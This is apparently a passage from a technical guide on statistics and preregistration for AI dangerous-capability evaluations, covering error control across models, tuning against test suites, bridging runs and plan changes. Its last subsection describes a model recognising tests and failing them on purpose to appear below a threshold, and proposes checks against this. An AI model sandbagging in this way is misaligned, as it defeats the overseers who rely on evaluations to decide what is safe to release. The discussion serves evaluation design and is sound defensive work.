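A developer also has to decide whether it needs one overall score or a separate result for each category of task. For a simplified case with J equally weighted categories, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calculates that building the overall interval from separate ones makes it at least √J times as wide, and that settling a given difference then takes on the order of J times as many tasks. With nine categories, the interval is at least three times as wide and the evaluation needs roughly nine times as many tasks.

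For dangerous capabilities, the overall score takes less testing but can be misleading. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks in one category and 5% in each of three others averages just under 19%, below a 20% threshold. The developer should test each category separately, using the full alpha for each test if every category has to pass.

### A series of models

An e-value is evidence about one model. Each new model has its own null hypothesis, so the developer must start again with a stake of 1. If 20 successive models are all at the threshold and the developer tests each independently at 2.5%, the chance of at least one false clearance is about 40%.

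The simplest remedy is a shrinking alpha series, which gives each successive model a smaller share of a fixed total α. One such series sets the level for model k at α/[k(k + 1)]. These levels add up to α even if the series never ends, and the guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other. With the fixed-size test, the number of straight failures needed rises slowly, to 32 for the fifth model and 38 for the tenth. The drawback is that harmless models are less likely to be cleared. A model with a 1% success rate has an 84% chance of failing 17 tasks in a row but only a 68% chance of failing 38.

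Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, lets the developer regain alpha. The developer starts with a budget, here 0.025. A test at level αₖ adds 0.025 to the budget if it rejects its null hypothesis and subtracts αₖ/(1 − αₖ) if it doesn't. The table assumes that the developer risks half of its budget on each model.

| Model | Shrinking series | Alpha-investing, no model cleared so far | Alpha-investing, every model cleared so far |
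|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.23% | 1.23% |
| 2 | 0.42% | 0.62% | 2.44% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 0.31% | 3.61% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.16% | 4.76% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 5.88% |

Alpha-investing gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of any false clearance. It limits the ratio of expected false rejections to one plus the expected total number of rejections. Related online methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. A scientist screening thousands of genes may accept a few percent of the reported discoveries being wrong.

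This is a poor fit for rule-out claims. A false clearance does the same harm whether the developer has correctly cleared two other models or 200. A developer that first cleared ten models too weak to be dangerous could then test the eleventh at a significance level of 12%. Models also tend to become more capable, so the tests would become more lenient as the danger increased. Some later methods, such as LORD++ from 2017, never set a test's level above the overall level, but controlling the false discovery rate would still allow more false clearances as the number of correct ones grew.

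Separate models may not need to share alpha. The case for sharing is strongest when the developer tests several versions and can release whichever one passes. If the developer decides whether to release each model separately, limiting the error rate for each model seems adequate, as long as the developer reports how many models it tested.

### Tuning against the suite

The methods above assume that earlier results on a task did not influence the model now being tested on it. Developers break this assumption whenever they adjust a model's prompt or training based on its results and then run the same tasks again. Adaptive overfitting is the resulting gap between the model's score on the reused tasks and its performance on new ones.

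Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in 2015. Suppose a contestant submits 100 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and learns only the total scores. The contestant then reverses every sheet that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote of the 100 sheets. The resulting sheet will score about 60%, although the same method would get 50% on new questions. Its z statistic is about 6.3, well above the 3.5 or so that a Bonferroni correction for all 101 submissions would require. Correcting for the number of looks doesn't prevent this false positive because the correction only covers answer sheets written in advance, and the last sheet was built from the scores of the others.

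Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of three points, very few of the random sheets would change the reported score, so the contestant would learn almost nothing from them. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the same year, compares each result on the developer's own data with the result on a hidden set. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the developer's own figure. Otherwise, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and uses up part of a limited budget.

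Both methods work by limiting what the developer can learn, so they offer little protection if the developer runs the suite and can read the model's answer to every task. Someone else would have to hold the tasks and return only the permitted scores.

Even without tuning, choosing the top score favours lucky results, an effect known as the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate its size by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and picking the winner in each. They measure how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark, then scale that excess down to estimate the effect for the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

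The correction lowered the two leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. Keeping the tasks private would not remove this bias, because it comes from the limited number of tasks.

Tuning can produce much larger errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four candidates, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of tasks. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate tasks by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements.

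Hu and Tang note that an anytime-valid test, one that permits any number of looks, loses its guarantee if someone first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the tasks in later rounds. Picking the best of a fixed list is easier to correct. The largest of ten e-values, divided by ten, is never more than their average, so it is still an e-value. The evaluator would then clear a model when its e-value reaches 400 instead of 40, which takes 33 straight failures. When earlier results shape each new candidate, there is no fixed list whose length the evaluator can divide by.

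*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by freezing a shortlist of tuned prompts and scoring it on tasks that the tuning never used. The method repeatedly splits those tasks, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to measure performance. In tests on 11 models, the best prompt's score on the full set averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Some of that gap isn't error, because the reference value is for a weighted mix of prompts instead of the single best one. The method's guarantee applies only after tuning has ended.

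In a rule-out test, luck and tuning can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten sets of safeguards, each of which leaves the model with a true success rate of 20%, and tests each on 100 different tasks. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 14%. If the developer also trains the model to refuse the tasks in the suite, the score could fall to zero while the model still succeeds on similar tasks outside the suite.

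Fresh tasks are the most reliable remedy if there are enough of them. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from a reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If the model fails the fresh test and the developer uses the results to tune it again, the next version needs new tasks and a new stake of 1.

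## Writing an evaluation plan that allows for changes

Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data, and fresh tasks guard against tuning, but readers also need to know what claim the developer set out to test and whether it changed along the way. The evaluator should therefore write a plan before the model attempts any test task. The plan fixes the claim and the evidence that will count, and lists the changes the evaluator may make during testing.

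### The plan in the order an evaluator would write it

The table gives a hypothetical plan for a developer who wants to show that a model succeeds on fewer than 20% of simulated attacks on a company network. The order of the steps matters because the developer has to define the population before drawing a sample, and decide on the looks before setting an error budget.

| Part of the plan | Hypothetical entry |
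|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | The success rate is below 20%; the null hypothesis is 20% or more |
| Task population | A sealed pool of 1,000 unrelated tasks written to one specification, from which the evaluator draws at random |
| Scoring | One attempt per task; a script checks whether the model reached the target file; timeouts count as failures |
| Elicitation effort | A named scaffold, a token limit per task, and two weeks of prompt tuning on separate practice tasks |
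| Looks | One after 100 tasks and one at the end, planned for 200 |
| Error budget | One-sided alpha of 0.025, thresholds of 2.963 and 1.969, and equal weights for the two stages |
| Permitted changes | A second stage of 100 to 200 tasks from the same pool |
| Access to interim results | Two statisticians see the scores; the training team learns only whether testing continues |
| Reporting | Every run, change and departure from the plan, whatever the result |

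The plan should state what result would defeat the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In this plan, a final statistic of 1.969 or less means no clearance, and the developer should state which safeguards would then stay in place.

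The plan has to specify the task population for the success rate, because the same runs can give different rates for different populations. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes success on the tasks an evaluator happened to run from success on a stated target population. Suppose a model solves 30% of the short tasks in a suite and 5% of the long ones. If 80 of the 100 tasks are long, it scores 10%. If real attacks are evenly split between short and long, the relevant rate is 17.5%.

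Scoring rules can move a result by more than the margin of a typical test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. In the same project, a bug in the code that extracted answers produced a false gap of 48 points, and someone discovered it only by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

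If an AI model does the scoring, the evaluator should fix that model's version too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay grading, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. The paper recommends rescoring a fixed set of answers on a schedule. In the study, rescoring a set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

Elicitation effort is the work evaluators do to get the model's best performance. In most research, the danger is that someone keeps adjusting prompts until an effect appears. A developer that wants to rule out a capability has the opposite incentive and may stop adjusting too soon. The plan should therefore set a minimum amount of effort, and the evaluator should do this work on practice tasks so that the test tasks remain unused until the test.

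### Sorting changes by what they do to the claim

An evaluator can combine evidence from before and after a change to the suite if the claim being tested stays the same. If the change replaces that claim or adds a new one, the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

| Change | Effect on the claim | Statistical treatment | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring fix made without seeing results | None, if it corrects an error | Rescore every run; no alpha needed | The fault, both versions of the scorer, and who had access to scores |
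| Planned extra tasks | None | Combination test with preset weights | Interim result, new stage size, and how the evaluator drew the tasks |
| Unplanned extra tasks | None, if they come from the same population | Conditional error, or e-values if the plan used them from the start | Reason for the extension, and what the person who chose it had seen |
| New elicitation | Covers what the model can do with a different setup | New test on fresh tasks | Both setups and the results with each |
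| New threshold | Changes how much capability counts as acceptable | Compare the upper confidence limit with both thresholds | Who moved it, when and why, and the result against each |
| New risk domain | Adds a claim | Separate test with its own error budget | What prompted it, and which released models had no such test |

A scoring fix is harder to handle once someone has seen the results. Suppose a model succeeds on 13 of 100 tasks. If a reviewer checks only those 13 and finds three that the scoring script should have rejected, the score falls to 10%. If the reviewer also checks the 87 failures and finds four correct solutions that the script missed, the score is 14%. A reviewer who doesn't know the original scores should therefore check both groups. The developer can also promise to clear the model only if it passes under both the old and the new scorer. If either scorer is correct, this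 rule can't produce a higher false clearance rate than using that scorer alone.

When an evaluation switches to better elicitation, an old success still shows that the model can do the task. But a failure with basic tools is weak evidence that the model would fail with better ones, so old failures can't count towards that stronger claim. A developer that tries several setups should require the model to meet the evaluation's criterion with all of them.

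A new risk domain needs its own tasks. The earlier rules for dividing alpha between capabilities apply to it.

Evaluators can also limit the number of changes. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-writing system, capped the number of modifications to the system and kept the failed attempts. Once the researchers had revealed the final test data, they could no longer tune a later version on those data and present the result as independent confirmation. A cap doesn't correct the error rate, but it lets readers see how much searching could have taken place.

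### A two-stage test with an enlarged second stage

The evaluator runs the first 100 tasks and the model succeeds on 13. If the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be 4 percentage points, so Z is (0.20 − 0.13)/0.04, or 1.75. Because Z is below 2.963, testing continues.

The statisticians now enlarge the second stage from 100 tasks to 150, as the plan allows. The model can then succeed on up to 24 of these tasks and still pass, compared with 15 of the original 100. If its true success rate is 13%, its chance of passing rises from a little under 80% to a little under 90%.

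The model succeeds on 20 of the 150 new tasks. The second stage alone gives a Z of 2.04, and the inverse-normal test combines the stages using the weights from the plan:

(1.75 + 2.04)/√2 = 2.68

This is above 1.969, so the data support the claim that the success rate is below 20%.

The z statistics rely on a normal approximation. To be more careful, the evaluator can compute each p-value as the exact binomial probability of the observed number of successes or fewer at a 20% success rate, then convert it to a z statistic.

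| | Stage one | Stage two | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 13 of 100 | 20 of 150 | |
| Z from the normal approximation | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| Exact one-sided p-value | 0.047 | 0.022 | |
| Z from the exact p-value | 1.68 | 2.01 | 2.60 |

The conclusion is the same. The exact version is slightly stricter than its nominal 2.5% because the number of successes must be a whole number, so the test can't use all of its alpha.

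The same weights and final threshold also give an upper confidence limit of about 18%. If the developer had raised the maximum acceptable rate from 15% to 20% after seeing the data, the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 20% would still be at most 2.5%, because the confidence limit doesn't depend on the maximum chosen. But the developer would have decided how much capability is acceptable after learning how much the model had, and a confidence interval can't justify that decision.

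All these figures assume that the tasks are unrelated. METR reports that a family of similar tasks in its suite can have up to 20 members. If the tasks in the example came in families of five with a correlation of 0.3, each z statistic would shrink by a third. The combined statistic would be 1.81, and the developer could not clear the model. The evaluator should also assign each family to a single stage, because the combination test assumes that first-stage results don't help predict second-stage results.

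### When the new tasks are harder

Now suppose the pool held too few tasks, so the experts wrote the 150 new ones during testing. They followed the same specification but produced harder attacks. A model that succeeds on 20% of tasks like the original ones succeeds on only 12% of the new ones.

The combined statistic is still 2.68. But a model at the original threshold would average 18 successes on the new tasks, so 20 successes are no evidence that this model is below it. If the second stage always used such tasks, the developer would clear a model at the threshold about 40% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

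The estimand has changed, as it did in the hypothetical trial that switched from pain to sleep. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the success rates on both kinds of task are at least 20%, but the developer wanted to know the rate on the original kind alone.

The model's scores alone don't show whether the difficulty changed, since 13% in both stages looks like a stable result. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, makes the general point that a score of 70% on easy questions doesn't represent the same ability as 70% on hard ones. The evaluator needs another source of information about difficulty.

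#### What a bridging run can detect

In a bridging run, the evaluator runs the same models on the old and new versions of a suite to measure how the change shifts scores. For example, six earlier models might attempt both sets of tasks several times.

| Earlier model | Success on the first 100 tasks | Success on the 150 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 4% |
| B | 14% | 8% |
| C | 21% | 13% |
| D | 30% | 20% |
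| E | 42% | 30% |
| F | 55% | 43% |

All six models do worse on the new tasks, by an average of 8.7 points. Some of that gap could be luck in which tasks the experts wrote. If a typical task's average success rate differs from the overall average by 30 points, two random sets of this size would differ by about 3.9 points, and a gap as large as 8.7 would occur about 2.5% of the time. Adding more models wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they would all attempt the same tasks.

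If we interpolate between models B and C, a 20% success rate on the old tasks corresponds to about 12% on the new ones. Against a threshold of 12%, the new model's 20 successes give a second-stage Z of −0.50 and a combined statistic of 0.88, so the developer can't clear the model. The developer could clear it only if the equivalent threshold were at least 16.5%.

An evaluator who uses an adjusted threshold should calculate it before seeing the new model's second-stage score, and use the low end of the threshold's plausible range. If the evaluator can't do that in time, it is safer to drop the new tasks from the test and write replacements.

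*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) similarly recommends running the same models on both versions of a revised benchmark, with paired tasks where possible, or treating the versions as separate comparisons.

Bridging is easier for AI models than for people because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, every model can answer every question, while human examinees rarely can. Evaluators can also keep some tasks in both versions of an evaluation. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests this for two versions of a Hugging Face leaderboard that share one benchmark.

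Old models can become unavailable, however. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it estimated new horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer public, some needed major changes to their scaffolds, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

METR also tested its new software by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. Without this check, METR could not have separated the effect of changing the software from the effect of changing the tasks. It accepted what it called a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a developer with a fixed threshold would need to set it again.

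#### What a bridging run can't settle

In the example, the new model matched model C on the new tasks, with 13%, but scored only 13% on the old tasks, where model C scored 21%. This gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the new model may have been unlucky in the first stage's tasks or lucky in the second's. It may also be better at the new kind of task than earlier models of similar ability, in which case their scores are a poor guide to the equivalent threshold for the new model.

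Some questions favour one developer's models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses models from half of the developers to look for questions with little of this bias, then scores models from the other half on those questions. An evaluator could choose bridging tasks in a similar way, but a new model might still have strengths that none of the earlier ones had.

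The shift may also differ between weak and strong models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models with horizons on both METR suites. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of new-suite horizons against old-suite horizons was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If one model had twice another's horizon on the old suite, it would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one, so no single conversion factor would be right for every model.

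Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. Costa calculates that they give 80% power to detect only departures of about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 models. A 10% error matters most for the strongest models. If the evaluator assumes a slope of 1 but the true slope is 1.1, the converted horizon will be about 19% too low for a model three doublings above the middle of the bridging group.

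Costa recommends choosing bridging models in advance, from different families and across the range of scores. Costa also recommends rerunning a panel of open-weight models, which would solve the problem of disappearing models because anyone can keep the files. But the panel would have to include models near the danger threshold, and the strongest models are often closed.

Even a perfect bridge can't show which set of tasks better represents a real attack. If the harder tasks are more realistic, the developer may have good reason to adopt them, but it should then set a threshold for them and start a new test.

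### What recent work on preregistration offers

Preregistration means making a dated record of hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Medical researchers have long registered trials this way, and AI researchers have begun to adapt the practice.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for experiments that treat models as participants. Researchers using it record the exact model version, full prompts, token limits, retry rules, and plans for handling refusals. They also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, and confirm that data collection hasn't begun.

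To show why these details matter, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates move towards a number they have just seen, a human bias called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and other choices, the results ranged from the reverse of anchoring to a stronger effect than people usually show. A researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing which combinations to include.

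The template allows staged designs if researchers write the decision rules in advance. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers switch to harder questions from a backup set if pilot accuracy is above 90%. That is fine for calibrating an experiment before its main stage. In a rule-out test, the same switch would change the estimand, even if the rule was written in advance. The evaluator would still need a threshold for the harder questions and a test that controls the error rate over both stages.

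Gringras's study is a useful example of a registered plan that was partly wrong. It tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored responses in the main analysis. The original registration included questions meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Gringras later realised that these questions tested factual knowledge about AI, kept them as a control, and registered a real sycophancy benchmark in an addendum. Gringras also added a sixth model to the five in the original plan.

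The report lists nine departures from the registration, so readers can judge each one. Gringras had already resolved four of them by following the original plan. The others include a different main statistical model and a configuration error that halved the output limit for scaffolded runs. The addendum deserves less weight than the original plan because it came after some early data collection, but a documented correction is much better than a sycophancy result based on the wrong questions.

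The study also registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. A claim to rule out an effect needs a limit like this. One scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin.

Other projects have dealt with particular kinds of change:

- For *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage by AI agents, the researchers named a replacement model in advance in case one proved unsuitable. They ran frontier models later under the same protocol but labelled those results exploratory and left them out of the confirmatory totals.
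- *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) keeps each registered file unchanged even if the researchers find a flaw after running experiments. The original remains the reference for every run made under it.
- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a hypothesis as unsupported because the planned rule gave that answer, although an exploratory analysis was more favourable. It also discloses that the study aimed for 180 to 220 base models and ended with 89.

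*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses what happens after testing with a system that combines information about models, benchmarks and individual results in one record. Its reporting framework, based on a review of 52 papers, covers design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication.

When they applied it to about 102,000 public results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Outsiders therefore have little chance of spotting a change that the developer doesn't disclose.

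The cards fill most fields automatically from published material, so they are easier to adopt than another long form. For the same reason, they rely on linked preregistration systems to record commitments made before a run, pilot tests, and changes during a run. A developer that wants to defend a rule-out claim would need both a registered plan with a log of changes and a card that links to them.

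### Objections to fixing a plan in advance

#### Release speed

Developers release models quickly, and METR says its limited capacity can lead it to measure a model some time after release or skip it altogether. Adding a step before testing, such as writing a plan, could make this worse. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) uses an invented dialogue to raise a related objection, that researchers have less need for advance review because language experiments are faster and easier to run than clinical trials.

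Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try many setups and report only one. This is convincing for AI evaluations, where a rerun may take only hours and a favourable result may be worth a lot. Registration also takes less work after the first time, since a developer can reuse most of a plan for its next model.

Writing and checking fresh tasks takes much longer than writing the plan, so a developer should build its task pool before the model is ready. The plan should also state what happens if the release date arrives first. In the example, a developer that stops after 100 tasks has a Z of 1.75 and has not cleared the model, so it would have to release the model with the stronger safeguards or wait.

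#### Secret tasks

If a developer publishes its test tasks, future models may learn the answers in training, and the tasks may help attackers. The developer can keep the tasks and the plan confidential and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file containing the plan. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to check that the plan is unchanged, since any alteration would produce a different code.

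A hash proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but the developer could publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the most convenient one. Giving the plan to a credible third party, which is an option in STREAM, prevents this if that party keeps every version. The same party could hold the tasks and run the tests. Bridging may also disclose secret tasks if the evaluator runs them on a competitor's model through the competitor's servers. Open-weight models avoid this because the evaluator can run them on its own computers.

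#### Capabilities that nobody expected

An evaluator may discover during testing that a model can do something dangerous that the plan didn't cover. Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue includes the worry that registration will discourage exploration, and the reply that researchers can reclassify the work as exploratory. The dialogue also includes a warning that a plan loses its value if researchers update it too often.

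For rule-out claims, the evaluator can block clearance as soon as an unplanned analysis finds danger, because refusing to clear a model can't cause a false clearance. If an unplanned analysis finds that the model is safe, the developer must confirm the finding with a registered test on fresh tasks before the model can be cleared. Exploration can then continue throughout testing without weakening the error guarantee.

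Søgaard and colleagues note that researchers may also explore first and register only the hypotheses that worked, and that language research often has no clear deadline for completing the plan, such as the enrolment of a trial's first patient. When a new model is tested on a sealed set of tasks, its first attempt at any of them provides that deadline. Server logs kept by an outside party would be stronger evidence of when that attempt happened than the developer's own statement.

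#### Models that behave differently when tested

The most serious objection is that a model may recognise a test and fail it deliberately. Suppose a model could succeed on 30% of the tasks in the example, but identifies half of them as tests and fails those on purpose. Its measured success rate would be 15%. With a second stage of 150 tasks, the developer would clear the model about half the time, even though its true success rate is well above the threshold.

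The evaluator can plan a check for this by writing two versions of each kind of task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and withholding clearance if the model does significantly better on the second. With 100 tasks in each version, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level would detect a difference between success rates of 15% and 30% about 70% of the time. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model to succeed on practice tasks and then test the copy, which may reveal abilities that the original was hiding.

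Neither check is conclusive, because the model may recognise the realistic version as a test too, and training may not bring out everything it can do. Even when a model isn't hiding anything, a result from one setup may not carry over to the setup people use. In Gringras's results, the same scaffold lowered one model's measured resistance to sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. The plan's 2.5% false clearance rate applies only to the model's behaviour under the test conditions, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way elsewhere.
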